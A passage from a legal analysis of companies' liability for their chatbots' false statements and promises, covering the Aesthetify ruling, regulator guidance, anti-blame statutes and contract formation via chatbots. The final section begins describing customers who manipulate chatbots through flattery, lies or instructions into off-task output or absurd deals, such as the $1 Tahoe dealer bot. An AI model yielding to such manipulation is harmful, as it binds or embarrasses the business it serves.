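The judges found that Aesthetify would have lost even if, as it argued, the law required only reasonable precautions. The court reasoned that people seriously considering a cosmetic procedure want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, especially since the media have reported on botched procedures for years. Aesthetify knew this, since it advertised its other doctors' specialist titles. It first denied advertising them, then conceded the point eight days before the hearing. It should have expected patients to ask the chatbot about its well-known directors, and it should have been obvious that the chatbot might hallucinate an answer. The repair was easy in April 2025, so Aesthetify could reasonably have made it before launch. The court added that health care calls for especially strict standards.

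This passage was not necessary to the result, but it may be the most useful part of the judgment for operators in other countries, because a court deciding a negligence claim would ask much the same question. The answer depends on exactly what the operator had to foresee. Nobody could have predicted that the chatbot would invent a specialism in aesthetic treatments, but the operator could have predicted both the question put to the chatbot and the risk that a language model would make up an answer.

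An operator that took this seriously would list the questions its customers are bound to ask and test the chatbot on them, especially where the true answer is unflattering or missing from the documents. Aesthetify's web pages were accurate, but they probably did not state explicitly that the directors lacked a specialist title, since few clinics would advertise that. If so, the model had nothing to contradict its guess. The court's reasoning would be weaker for a question no one could have expected, and the court did not decide whether a leading question would change the outcome.

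### "Everyone knows that AI makes mistakes"

Finally, Aesthetify argued that the answers could not have influenced anyone, because consumers know that AI is unreliable and would in any case look at the doctors' profiles on the website, which were correct. This argument mattered because a misleading statement is unlawful in Germany only if it can lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

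The court saw no basis in general experience for assuming that consumers regard a chatbot's answer as something to fact-check. It said many particularly trust computer-generated answers because they see machines as less prone to error than people. The judgment cites no evidence for this, and consumers may stop believing it as they get used to language models. The court also reasoned that the clinic would hardly have chosen a chatbot to communicate with customers if they distrusted chatbots as much as Aesthetify claimed. This argument will hold up better over time. The accurate profiles did not help Aesthetify, just as the accurate web page had not helped Air Canada in *Moffatt*.

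The judgment does not mention a warning beside the chat window, so an operator that displays a clear, specific warning there could still argue that it changes what an average consumer believes.

### The order, and whether it will stand

The court barred Aesthetify from using any of the three titles for its directors. Each future culpable breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of the directors for up to six months, but the court imposed no fine for the original answers. Aesthetify must pay Verbraucherzentrale NRW the €260 for its letter, with interest, and bear the costs of the case.

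The order covers only these three titles as the chatbot used them in the recorded conversation, so if the chatbot next invented a low price or a false success rate, the association would have to start again. Aesthetify could not escape the order by pointing out that it had already fixed the problem, because German courts presume that a business that has broken the rule once may do so again. Normally, only a signed undertaking with a penalty for breach removes that presumption. The presumption is sensible for a language model, since a later update can undo a repair. That risk might also make an operator hesitate to sign an undertaking.

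The order did not depend on fault, but Aesthetify can be fined for breaching it only if the breach is culpable. Fault would also matter if a patient claimed damages, because German law compensates consumers for misleading practices only where the business acted intentionally or negligently. Such a patient would presumably cite the judges' remarks on foreseeability.

The association filed the case directly in the Higher Regional Court because Germany sends claims of this type there first. The Hamm judges gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final in June 2026. No report that Aesthetify has appealed seems to have appeared since.

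DLA Piper sees the judgment as one of two emerging signs that judges will not treat chatbot statements differently from static content. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court likewise held, in LG München I (2026), that Google's AI summaries of search results are Google's own statements, and issued an interim injunction against summaries that falsely linked two publishers to fraud. Unlike Aesthetify, Google could invoke the lenient rules for search engines, and its position is less settled. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* (2026) reports that Google plans to appeal, and kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II* reports that a Berlin court took the opposite view in a trade mark case.

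### What regulators expect of operators

Regulators in several countries have reached the same position on attribution without waiting for a court ruling. The UK's CMA, which can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, took this position in guidance dated 9 March 2026. Most of the guidance covers what businesses should do before and after launch.

The CMA expects businesses to work out, before launching chatbots, what data the chatbots need and how to prompt them so that they respect customers' statutory rights and don't mislead people, "both through what they do and do not say". For example, if a kettle breaks after three weeks and the shop's chatbot says only that the shop takes returns within 14 days, the answer is accurate but misleading because it omits the customer's separate statutory right to reject faulty goods. Businesses should also test and correct chatbots before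 customers use them. If a vendor supplies the chatbot, the business should check that the vendor has done this work, and may break the law if it doesn't.

Once a chatbot has launched, the CMA wants "a human in the loop" who actively checks that it is making correct decisions. In its examples, someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews conversations, complaints and feedback, rather than approving every reply. If the review finds that the chatbot keeps misstating cancellation rights, the business should quickly change the chatbot's prompts or workflows, and even faster if it talks to many people or to vulnerable people.

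Under the CMA's guidance, a business that takes all these steps is still ultimately responsible if its AI agent does something illegal. Testing and monitoring reduce the number of false answers and may lead the regulator to prioritise other cases, but a company should not expect them to work as a defence.

On 18 November 2026, New Zealand's Commerce Commission published similar guidance, which created no new law. Xinhua's *New Zealand regulator issues AI guidance for businesses* (2026) quotes the Commission's deputy chair, Anne Callinan, as saying that using AI "does not shift that accountability and responsibility". An earlier Commission presentation, *Navigating the rise of AI*, used the Canadian tribunal's Air Canada ruling as an example.

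The guidance is based on the Fair Trading Act 1986. Strydom (2026), in *What the Commerce Commission's Guidance Means for Employers*, writes that a business may be responsible under the Act if its chatbot's responses mislead consumers, and that each breach can cost it up to NZ$600,000. The Commission recommends reviewing AI-generated content before publication, which is practical for advertisements but not live conversations, and testing chatbots regularly. Mitchell (2026), in *New Zealand warns businesses AI won't shift legal risk*, reads the guidance as also ruling out passing responsibility to a software vendor when a business makes offers to consumers.

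In New Zealand, a business needs reasonable grounds for any claim about its products, and the Commerce Commission warns that AI output alone is not necessarily evidence that a claim is true, as News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) reports. If a chatbot tells a customer that a jacket is waterproof to a depth nobody has tested, the shop could be in breach even if the claim turns out to be true. The safest course is to let the chatbot repeat only product claims that someone has checked.

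According to News Wire, each separate breach may carry its own penalty, and in August 2026 a court ordered the company behind The TV Shop to pay NZ$1,104,000 for a range of conduct that included undisclosed reviews by staff. That case did not involve AI. If a chatbot gave a thousand customers the same false answer, it is unclear whether a court would count one breach, because the operator made one mistake in setting it up, or a thousand, because each customer was misled.

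Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, likewise says in a report on developments in AI that information from a chatbot must comply with the Australian Consumer Law. The law firm Lander & Rogers considers refunds and returns one of the biggest risks. Australian consumers have statutory rights when goods are defective, and the ACCC has already sought significant penalties from businesses that misdescribed those rights through older channels. A chatbot trained on a shop's returns policy is likely to repeat any errors in it.

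In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, has warned companies not to misrepresent what a chatbot is or what it can do, according to Fenwick's *FTC Outlines Five Don'ts for AI Chatbots*. That warning is about how companies present their chatbots, but the general ban on deception seems broad enough to cover a chatbot's false answer about a refund. It is unclear whether the FTC or any state attorney general has yet acted against a company over false answers from its own customer-service chatbot.

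### Laws against blaming the AI

Two American states have passed laws on the argument that Aesthetify tried in Hamm. California Civil Code section 1714.46, passed as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The rule has been in force since 1 January 2026, and its definition of AI is broad enough to include a chatbot built on a language model.

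AB 316 gives customers no new claim. Someone who sues for negligence still has to show that the operator failed to take ordinary care and that this caused their loss. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", and the section expressly preserves the defendant's other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of another person or company. Senators clarified the bill's effect on defences and evidence in September 2025, shortly before it passed, according to the California Legislature's analysis of *AB 316*.

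Of Aesthetify's arguments, the California section would rule out only the claim that a clinic isn't responsible because its chatbot acted on its own. If a misled patient sued a similar clinic in California, the clinic could still argue that it had no reason to foresee the false answer, or that the patient should have checked the doctors' profiles. It could also blame the firm that built the chatbot, which might reduce the clinic's share of the damages.

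Even that distinction may be hard to maintain. "The model did this by itself" and "nobody could have foreseen that the model would do this" are nearly the same excuse, and a competent lawyer will use the second wording. The outcome will then depend largely on how generally a court describes what the operator had to foresee. If the court asks whether the operator could have foreseen the exact false sentence, operators will nearly always win, and the section will have achieved little. If it asks, as the Hamm judges did, whether customers could be expected to ask the question and whether the model might invent an answer, operators will often lose.

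In Utah, a business that breaks a statute enforced by the state's consumer-protection division cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement, carried out the unlawful act or helped with it. *S.B. 226* introduced this rule with effect from 7 May 2025. It was amended and renumbered in 2026 and is now section 13-77-102 of the Utah Code.

California's section helps a person who sues over harm, while Utah's helps a regulator, who does not have to show harm. Utah's wording also fits chatbots more closely because it mentions statements as well as acts. Under Utah's section, a business can still argue that the statement was not misleading, or that the consumer statute in question requires knowledge or intent that it lacked.

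Neither law changes the likely outcome of a case much. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for itself, and Aesthetify argued that its chatbot acted autonomously. Both lost, even though no special statute ruled out those arguments. These laws rule them out in advance, so the customer or regulator doesn't have to argue the point against a company with more lawyers.

### Telling customers that they are talking to an AI

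Separate rules require businesses to disclose that a chatbot is an AI. The broadest, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, requires that people be informed they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious from the circumstances. It has applied since 2 August 2026 and also covers businesses outside Europe whose systems reach European users, as MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *AI transparency* (2026) told companies in New Zealand.

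The duty to inform people falls on the system's "provider", which is not always the vendor. The Act's definition includes a company that has a system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name. An operator that commissions a chatbot and gives it its own branding may therefore have this duty.

Article 50 of the AI Act does not require a chatbot's answers to be true. In the Google case, LG München I noted that the Act offers people only a complaint to the supervising authority and leaves their other legal remedies unchanged. A clinic that labels its chatbot correctly complies with Article 50, but it still breaks unfair-competition law if it lets the chatbot invent specialist titles.

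In the UK, the CMA says a business should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. It derives this duty from the ban on misleading customers, and the UK has no general labelling rule for chatbots. Disclosure may matter a good deal to someone describing a medical condition to a travel insurer, but probably not to someone asking about opening hours. New Zealand's Commerce Commission is similarly flexible, saying that businesses should in some situations consider disclosing their use of AI.

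Utah has more precise rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) explains that a business must disclose that its chatbot is generative AI if a customer makes a "clear and unambiguous request", which would presumably include asking "Are you a real person?" People in regulated occupations must disclose it prominently, without being asked, in high-risk interactions. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, these are interactions that involve sensitive data, such as health or financial information, or advice on which a customer may base a significant decision.

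Each breach can cost a business up to $2,500. A safe harbour protects the business from enforcement if the chatbot itself discloses that it is AI, and Alston & Bird report that the condition includes disclosing this at the outset. This protection concerns the duty to disclose. It would not help a shop whose properly labelled chatbot misstates a customer's refund rights, because Utah's other rule prevents the shop from blaming the AI.

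Labels could still affect disputes about false answers. An operator will argue that a customer who knew they were talking to a machine should have been more sceptical. But the Hamm judges believed that consumers trust machines more than they trust people. If the judges were right, the label could make customers less careful.

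## When does a chatbot's promise become a binding contract?

A regulator can order a shop to stop quoting a price it won't honour, but a customer who wants the goods at that price normally needs a contract. In English law and the systems derived from it, a contract requires an offer, an acceptance, something of value from each side (consideration) and terms clear enough to enforce. Each side must also appear to intend a legal commitment. That last requirement seems hard to apply to chatbots, because a language model has no intentions in the legal sense and its operator usually learns of the promise only afterwards.

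### What a reasonable customer would understand

Courts judge intention by an objective test, under which a company's words mean what a reasonable person in the customer's position would take them to mean, whatever the company privately intended. The classic statement comes from *Smith v Hughes* (1871), an English dispute over a sale of oats. Mr Justice Blackburn said that if a man behaves so that a reasonable person would think he is agreeing to the other side's terms, and the other side contracts in that belief, the contract binds him as if he had meant to agree. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Virginia's highest court enforced a $50,000 farm sale that the owner had written on the back of a restaurant bill. He said he had been joking, but the buyer had no reason to think so.

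For a chatbot, this means the operator's price list and its instructions to the model matter only if the customer knew, or should have known, about them. Suppose a furniture shop tells its chatbot never to give more than 10% off, but the chatbot offers a customer 25% off a sofa during the January sale. A court would probably treat the message as the shop's offer, because the customer can't see the instruction and a 25% discount is unsurprising at that time of year. If the chatbot offered 95% off, a reasonable customer would suspect an error, and the shop could invoke the law of mistake.

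Courts usually treat advertisements and shop displays as invitations to customers to make an offer, which the shop can then turn down. If they were offers, a shop with ten sofas would be in breach of contract as soon as an eleventh customer accepted. A chatbot's reply is often closer to an offer than an advertisement is, because it goes to one person and can name one item at one price. A general statement such as "Sofas start at $900" commits the shop to very little, but if the chatbot writes "I can let you have the green one for $900, shall I place the order?", the shop is probably bound as soon as the customer agrees.

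Scotland has put the objective test into statute in the Contract (Formation and Remedies) (Scotland) Act 2026. Wills explains in *Scotland's new Contract Act* that a message counts as an offer if a reasonable person receiving it would think the sender meant to be committed once the other side agreed, and if the law can give effect to its terms. The offer can be made to the public at large, which suits online booking systems. Wills also warns that businesses may make contracts by accident through email, telephone or messaging platforms, and recommends internal controls on who can bind the business. A company that uses a chatbot for sales has the same reason to set such controls.

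In most common-law countries, even a promise that a customer takes seriously is generally not a contract unless the customer gives something in return, which is called consideration. If an airline's chatbot apologises for a delay and promises a $100 voucher, the passenger has given nothing new in return, so there is generally no contract. The passenger might still have a claim under promissory estoppel if they relied on the promise and lost out as a result, though in England the doctrine can generally be used only as a defence. A promise of $100 off the next booking is easier to enforce, because the passenger accepts it by paying for another flight. German and Chinese contract law do not require consideration.

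### Contracts with machines before language models

Companies made contracts through unattended machines long before they had chatbots. In 1964 Francis Thornton drove up to an automatic car park in London. A notice at the entrance gave the charges, a light turned from red to green and a machine pushed out a ticket. Small print on the ticket referred to conditions posted inside the building, one of which excluded liability for injuries to customers. Thornton suffered serious injuries in an accident when he came back for his car.

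In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the Court of Appeal refused to let the company rely on that condition. Lord Denning reasoned that a company makes an offer by holding its machine out as ready for use, and that Thornton accepted by driving in far enough to trigger it. The ticket therefore came too late to add terms, and Denning observed that a driver who disliked them could not change them by objecting to the machine. The other two judges reached the same result on the narrower ground that the company had not done enough to draw attention to such a harsh condition. One of them left open when the contract was formed.

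Under Denning's analysis, the order of messages matters. If a chatbot names a price, the customer agrees, and a line then appears saying that staff must approve all prices, that condition comes too late, like the terms on the car park ticket. An operator that wants such a condition has to show it before the customer agrees. The comparison is imperfect in one respect, because the car park company chose every term on the notice at its entrance, while a company using a language model may not have chosen the price.

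*State Farm v. Bockhorst*, a 1972 American decision, comes closer to that problem. A motorist's policy had lapsed because he had not paid the premium. He paid after having an accident, and State Farm's computer then reinstated the policy from a date before the accident. State Farm argued that a computer's mistake should not bind it to cover the accident. The judges said that "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault" and blamed errors by State Farm's staff.

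That reasoning fits language models badly, but the result in *Bockhorst* is still easy to defend in a contract case, because the objective test depends on how the customer reasonably understood the output, not on how the machine produced it. A customer who receives a plausible renewal notice is therefore in the same position whether a programming error or a hallucination caused it.

### Statutes for automated contracts

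Legislatures began to confirm this approach in the 1990s, mainly to remove doubts about online shopping. In the United States, the main text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. Under Section 14, a person can form a contract by interacting with an "electronic agent", a program that initiates actions or responds without a human reviewing them. Two such programs can also form a contract with each other, even if no individual knew what the programs were doing.

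Section 14 removes only the objection that a contract needs a human on both sides. Ordinary law still governs the terms of the contract, so a court must decide whether "I can let you have it for $900" was an offer and whether the customer accepted it. The drafters' official comment describes an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. It also anticipates that AI might one day allow programs to act autonomously, and leaves courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

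Section 10 of UETA lets customers undo some mistaken orders placed through a chatbot. Suppose someone means to order one kettle, types "11", and the chatbot places the order without asking for confirmation. The customer can cancel the order by promptly telling the shop, taking reasonable steps to return what arrived and not using any of it. The customer does not have this right if the chatbot gave an opportunity to prevent or correct the error, for example by asking "You are ordering 11 kettles, is that right?" The shop has no matching right when its own chatbot gets the number wrong. Section 10 leaves that error to the general law, including the law of mistake.

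The most recent international text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, published with an official guide by the UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL (2025). The commission adopted it in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to governments that December. A model law has no legal force until a country enacts it. This one covers both systems that follow fixed rules and systems with unpredictable output, and the guide mentions interactive chatbots as one kind of automated negotiation tool. The model law can apply to consumer contracts, but consumer-protection law takes priority where the two conflict.

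Article 7 determines whose act an automated output is. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding this, and if they haven't, the output is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Because a customer also uses a shop's chatbot in the everyday sense, the guide lists factors for identifying who has the strongest link to the output, such as who deployed the system, who controls how it operates and who benefits from the result. For a chatbot that sells a shop's goods, these factors all point to the shop. The output is not attributed to a vendor that merely hosts the software, but the shop keeps any claim it has against that vendor. Article 7 also prevents a company from denying attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

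Under Article 8, a company can accept that an output was its own and still prevent the customer from relying on it. This applies only if the company could not reasonably have expected the output and the customer knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. The article can defeat the whole contract or a single term. UNCITRAL made it optional because some participants thought that existing law was enough and that a special rule might interfere with it.

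The first condition could be hard to apply to a language model. Every operator can expect its chatbot to quote a wrong price sometimes, but hardly any could expect the particular wrong price that a customer received. Under the guide, courts should consider all the circumstances of the particular action, which favours asking whether the operator could have expected that specific price. If courts take this approach, most hallucinated prices will meet the first condition, and the outcome will depend on whether the customer should have realised that something was wrong.

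The drafters also considered a rule on what a company "knows" or "intends" when software contracts for it. One suggestion was to look at how the company had designed the system and the circumstances in which it was deployed, but the drafters left the matter to judges. Singapore's courts had already had to decide whose knowledge counted in *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over mistaken prices in automated trading.

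No national enactment of the Model Law seems to have attracted wide notice so far. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that the Commonwealth has prepared a model statute to help its members adopt this and other recent UNCITRAL texts. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard clauses for contracts between businesses, but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them. Most customers will therefore rely on older electronic-commerce statutes and ordinary contract law for some time.

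### BMW Toronto's chatbot

A 2026 dispute in Canada arose from a few casual words in a chatbot's text message. Zack Giacomelli bought a used 2021 BMW X3 from the dealership BMW Toronto in 2023. When the car needed expensive repairs, he asked whether the dealership would buy it back. He then received a text message from "Quinn from BMW Toronto", according to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*. Giacomelli didn't know that Quinn was a chatbot.

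Quinn asked about the car, which was at the dealership for the repairs, and offered C$27,162.79. Edelstein (2026) reports in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* that this was exactly what Giacomelli still owed on it. The message described the deal as "no money owing, and no cash back", according to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*. Ontario law, like UETA, lets a person form a contract with an electronic agent, so the fact that Quinn was software did not by itself prevent a deal.

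This message was very probably an offer. It went to one person and named a price to the cent for a particular car. A dealer's quote for a used car is often an estimate until someone has inspected the vehicle, but the dealership already had this one in its workshop. Clearing a loan in exchange for the car is a recognisable kind of deal, so the match between the price and the loan balance did not necessarily mean that something had gone wrong.

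If Giacomelli had replied "yes", there would have been a contract at C$27,162.79, subject to any argument about mistake. Instead he asked for C$28,000. Under a rule that dates back to *Hyde v Wrench* (1840), a counter-offer ends the original offer, so the person who makes it can't then accept the first price. Only asking whether the company could go higher doesn't end the offer. The exact wording of Giacomelli's message therefore matters, but both The Autopian and Edelstein describe it as a counter-offer. If that is right, there was still no contract, and the only offer left was Giacomelli's own, at C$28,000.

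Quinn answered that this "sounds reasonable" and proposed that he come in to "lock in today at 3:30". The hardest question in the case is whether those words accepted the C$28,000. A lawyer consulted by CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, thought it reasonable to believe that there was an agreement, because the chatbot had arranged a meeting to complete it. People often agree on a price first and sign the papers later, and a contract can exist from the moment they agree. But salespeople also say "sounds reasonable" while still negotiating, and proposing to "lock in" a deal suggests that it is not yet final.

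The dealership could also point to gaps in the deal. The car was in for a costly repair, and the reported messages leave open who would pay for work already done and whether the price assumed a working car. A court can enforce a sale with some details missing if the parties have settled the essentials. Here the car and the price were certain, so the gaps would weaken Giacomelli's case but not defeat it. A court could rule either way on acceptance, and a plain "Yes, we agree to $28,000" would have made his case much stronger.

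Moments later a sales consultant called to revoke the offer, explained that Quinn was a chatbot, and said the dealership would pay at most C$20,000. A party can withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it. If "sounds reasonable" was an acceptance, the call came too late and the dealership was breaking a contract to pay C$28,000. If it was not, the dealership no longer had an offer to revoke, so the consultant was only rejecting Giacomelli's counter-offer and neither side owed the other anything.

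The difference would have been worth up to C$8,000 to him if C$20,000 was a fair price for the car. He had hardly had time to lose anything by relying on the chatbot's words in the few moments before the call, so he would have recovered much less for negligent misrepresentation, the claim Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada. The Autopian took that ruling as a sign that the law was on his side. The ruling supports him on attribution, but it doesn't establish that a chatbot's offer creates a contract.

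The dealership reinstated the C$27,162.79 offer after CBC contacted it. Its sales manager said an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the loan balance as the purchase price, and Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026) gives a similar explanation. The reinstatement was a new offer, and Giacomelli's acceptance plainly created a contract. No court had ordered the dealership to pay, despite the word "forced" in Edelstein's headline. The dealership paid C$837.21 less than the price Quinn had called reasonable.

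### The promise of 100,000 yuan

In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China refused to enforce a much larger promise from a chatbot. The defendant had developed the general-purpose chatbot and offered it to the public, rather than using it to sell other goods. According to the Chinese legal newspaper 浙江法治报 (2026), a user surnamed Liang asked the chatbot on 29 June 2025 about applying to a university, and it described a campus incorrectly. When he objected, it insisted that the campus existed and promised him 100,000 yuan, about US$14,000, if its information was wrong. He then showed it the university's own admissions information, and it admitted the error and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

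Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG wrongly dates the dismissal to January 2026. The court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had already taken effect. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) cites that announcement and dates the ruling to December. Neither party appealed. The court had not released the full judgment when CTILS published its account in February 2026, so commentators were relying on the court's summary.

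The court found no binding promise, for three reasons. First, under Chinese law only people, companies and other organisations can make a legally effective declaration of intent, so AI cannot make one, and the court said it cannot act as a messenger, agent or representative for someone else's declaration either. Second, the court found no evidence that the developer had used the chatbot to set or convey an intention to pay compensation. Third, given common social understanding and business practice, the user could not reasonably rely on randomly generated text as a commitment by the developer.

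The first reason would make online shopping unworkable if it applied to every automated system, since an order page isn't a legal person either. But Article 48 of China's E-Commerce Law provides that when a party uses an automated information system to conclude or perform a contract, the act has legal effect for that party. A seller that sets up a chatbot to take orders seems to fall squarely within this rule. The seller can be a party to the contract even though the chatbot, which lacks legal personality, can't.

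The second reason is more difficult for customers. A seller that uses a chatbot to quote its prices is using it to convey an intention to sell. But suppose the list price of a phone is 3,000 yuan and the chatbot invents a price of 2,500. If a Chinese court required an intention to sell at that exact price, no hallucinated price would bind the seller, however normal it looked to the customer. If a general intention to make sales through the chatbot were enough, the 2,500 yuan price could bind the seller. The Hangzhou court did not have to choose, because the developer had not set up its chatbot to promise compensation.

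The third reason hardly applies to a sales chatbot. Shops routinely quote prices, whereas software developers don't normally offer strangers 100,000 yuan during an argument about a campus. The developer had also displayed notices about AI-generated content on the welcome page, in the user agreement and within the interface. A shop could display the same notices, but they would be less convincing next to a button marked "Buy now". Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* mentions a Chinese security guard to whom an AI offered 100,000 yuan for the rights to his poems, with a proposed date for signing, but the deal never happened. His belief in the offer was more understandable than a belief in the campus promise, because companies do buy writing, although a general-purpose chatbot doesn't buy it on a publisher's behalf.

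Ivy Liang concludes from the judgment that AI providers are not bound by hallucinated promises. That is a fair summary for providers of general-purpose chatbots, but it may not apply to an operator whose chatbot sells the operator's own products.

The court found no contract, then considered whether the developer had wrongfully harmed the user. It treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault rather than rely on strict liability. The developer had warned users and used the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. The court considered this sufficient for a general information service, but said that developers in fields such as health care must meet higher standards. The user also had not shown any loss, because the false information had not affected his later decisions.

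### The chatbot as a tool

Lawyers who agree that software can't be a party to a contract still disagree about how its words become the company's. The simpler theory treats a chatbot as a tool, like a telephone or a printing press. UNCITRAL takes this view in its guide, which describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality and avoids saying that they make "decisions". On this theory, the customer doesn't need to ask what the chatbot had permission to say, because the company is speaking through it.

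The best argument for the tool theory is that it puts the risk on the only party that can reduce it. The company chose the chatbot, gave it a task, and benefits from not paying someone to answer the messages. The customer can't inspect the prompt or tell a copied price from an invented one. If the company could disown a price just because it hadn't meant the chatbot to quote it, customers would have to confirm every quote with an employee, and the chatbot would lose most of its purpose. The theory also applies equally to scripted menus and language models, so courts don't have to decide how autonomous a program must be before different rules apply.

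Attributing a chatbot's words to the company does not make the company liable for everything the chatbot produces. A court still has to decide whether a reasonable customer would have understood the words as an offer, and whether the company can rely on mistake as a defence. In *Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999), an American court refused to enforce an advertisement that appeared to offer a Harrier fighter jet for Pepsi points. The advertisement was undoubtedly Pepsi's own, but no reasonable viewer would have taken it seriously.

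A more serious problem is that calling a chatbot a tool doesn't settle how much of its output should be attributed to the company using it. The Hangzhou court also considered whether the developer had used its chatbot as a tool, and looked for a specific intention that the tool had conveyed. Under UNCITRAL's Article 7, the company's use of the system for the relevant purpose is enough to attribute the output to it, even if the result was unexpected. The two approaches would lead to opposite results for the invented phone price. UNCITRAL's is more convincing for ordinary sales, because the Hangzhou court's approach makes customers' rights depend on facts inside the company that they cannot discover.

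### The chatbot as an agent

The other theory borrows from the law on human representatives. Actual authority is the power a principal has given its agent to bind the principal, including whatever power the agent reasonably needs to do the job. Apparent authority arises when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has that power. Riedl and Desai give the example of an employee who has the title of vice president, with a business card and a purchase order that show it. A supplier can hold the company to a large contract the employee signed, even if the company had privately forbidden it.

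Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this to customer-service chatbots. On this view, a company's prompts and scripts define what the chatbot may do, but the customer sees only a branded window in an official service channel and a chatbot that speaks confidently for the business. The customer judges the chatbot's authority from those features. A hidden instruction never to discount by more than 10% would therefore have no effect on the furniture customer, but a clear notice above the chat that only staff can change prices would.

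The strongest argument for the agency theory is that it can distinguish between a chatbot's roles. A car dealer's chatbot that only books test drives has a narrower apparent role than one that values used cars. If the test-drive chatbot offers C$27,000 for a customer's car, the dealer can say that it never held the chatbot out as a buyer. Courts have centuries of cases about employees who exceed their role. The tool theory has no obvious equivalent, though the objective test can draw some of the same distinctions. Hinojosa adds that apparent authority gives companies a reason to supervise their chatbots, since they can't avoid liability by pointing to private restrictions on what the chatbot may do.

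Apparent authority must come from the principal's conduct, so an employee can't create it by claiming to have it. By analogy, the chatbot message "I am authorised to approve this" should not count towards apparent authority, but the name "Quinn from BMW Toronto" should if the dealership chose it. This limit is hard to apply to a chatbot because both reach the customer in the same window and tone, and the customer cannot tell which words a manager wrote and which the model produced. A fair court would have to give the customer some benefit of that doubt, which brings the agency theory close to the tool theory.

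The BMW case also shows that customers and industry insiders can see authority differently. In the comments on The Autopian's article, one reader objected that a human in Quinn's position wouldn't have had permission to value cars either. Another quoted a message in which Quinn promised to have "the team review it for a value". If that message came before the price, Giacomelli had good reason to think someone with authority had approved the figure. If it came afterwards, he should have taken it as a warning that the price was not yet final.

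### Why it matters that software is not a person

The most obvious objection to the agency theory is that a chatbot can't be a legal agent because it can't agree to act for anyone. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, states in a comment that a computer program can be neither principal nor agent, only an instrument of whoever uses it. Hinojosa replies that apparent authority doesn't require courts to recognise AI as a person. That reply works if a court uses agency law as an analogy for what customers may reasonably believe, but not if the court applies the doctrine literally, because there is no agent whose authority could be apparent.

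One of agency law's safeguards also has no equivalent for chatbots. When a human agent makes a deal without authority, the customer can sue the agent, because the law assumes the agent guaranteed that the authority existed. Riedl and Desai describe this as protection for outsiders who can't check an agent's authority. A customer can't sue Quinn, so if a court strictly applied the limits on a chatbot's authority, the customer could be left with no claim against anyone. That is a good reason to interpret unclear limits against the company.

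Ordinary agency law can still apply to the people and companies that use a chatbot. A marketing firm that runs a chatbot for a car dealer, for example, is a legal person and may be the dealer's agent, with authority to offer only certain prices. UNCITRAL notes that the Model Law leaves agency law in place because the person to whom an output is attributed may be using the system on someone else's behalf.

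For most chatbot promises the two theories give the same answer, since under both a limit protects the company only if the customer can see it. They may differ in practice over who has to prove what. Under the agency theory, the customer would normally have to show that the company had held the chatbot out as able to make the deal. Under the tool theory, the words are the company's from the start, so the company has to explain why the customer shouldn't rely on them. This suits consumer sales better, because the company holds the evidence about its chatbot.

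The difference between contract formation under UETA and apparent authority grows when no person reads the messages. UETA allows a customer's AI shopping agent and a seller's chatbot to form a contract without either human knowing the terms. Apparent authority, however, depends on what the customer reasonably believed, and a customer who never saw the exchange can't have formed a belief about it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that existing law and technical standards don't reliably connect an AI agent's acts to a legally responsible person, especially where agents from several organisations work together. They propose a register that links each AI agent to identified legal persons. The register is needed more when the two programs negotiate through other companies' systems than when a customer chats on an airline's own website, where the customer hardly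 needs it because the site identifies the airline.

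## What if the customer talked the chatbot into the deal?

The rules on chatbot promises protect a customer who reasonably believed that the company meant what its chatbot said. Some customers don't believe that. They flatter the chatbot, lie to it or give it instructions until it offers a price that no employee would have agreed to, and then ask the company to honour it. They can argue that the price came from the company's own system, but they know they manipulated the system to get it.

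Two such incidents became well known, one at an American car dealer and one at a small British shop. No court seems to have ruled on either, so the likely answers come from older cases about mispriced goods and from a Singapore dispute over trades between computer programs.

### The $1 Tahoe

In December 2023 Chris White, a software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, when he noticed that its chatbot was "powered by ChatGPT". Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that he asked the chatbot for computer code, got it and posted screenshots. Other people then came to the site to see what else the chatbot would do.

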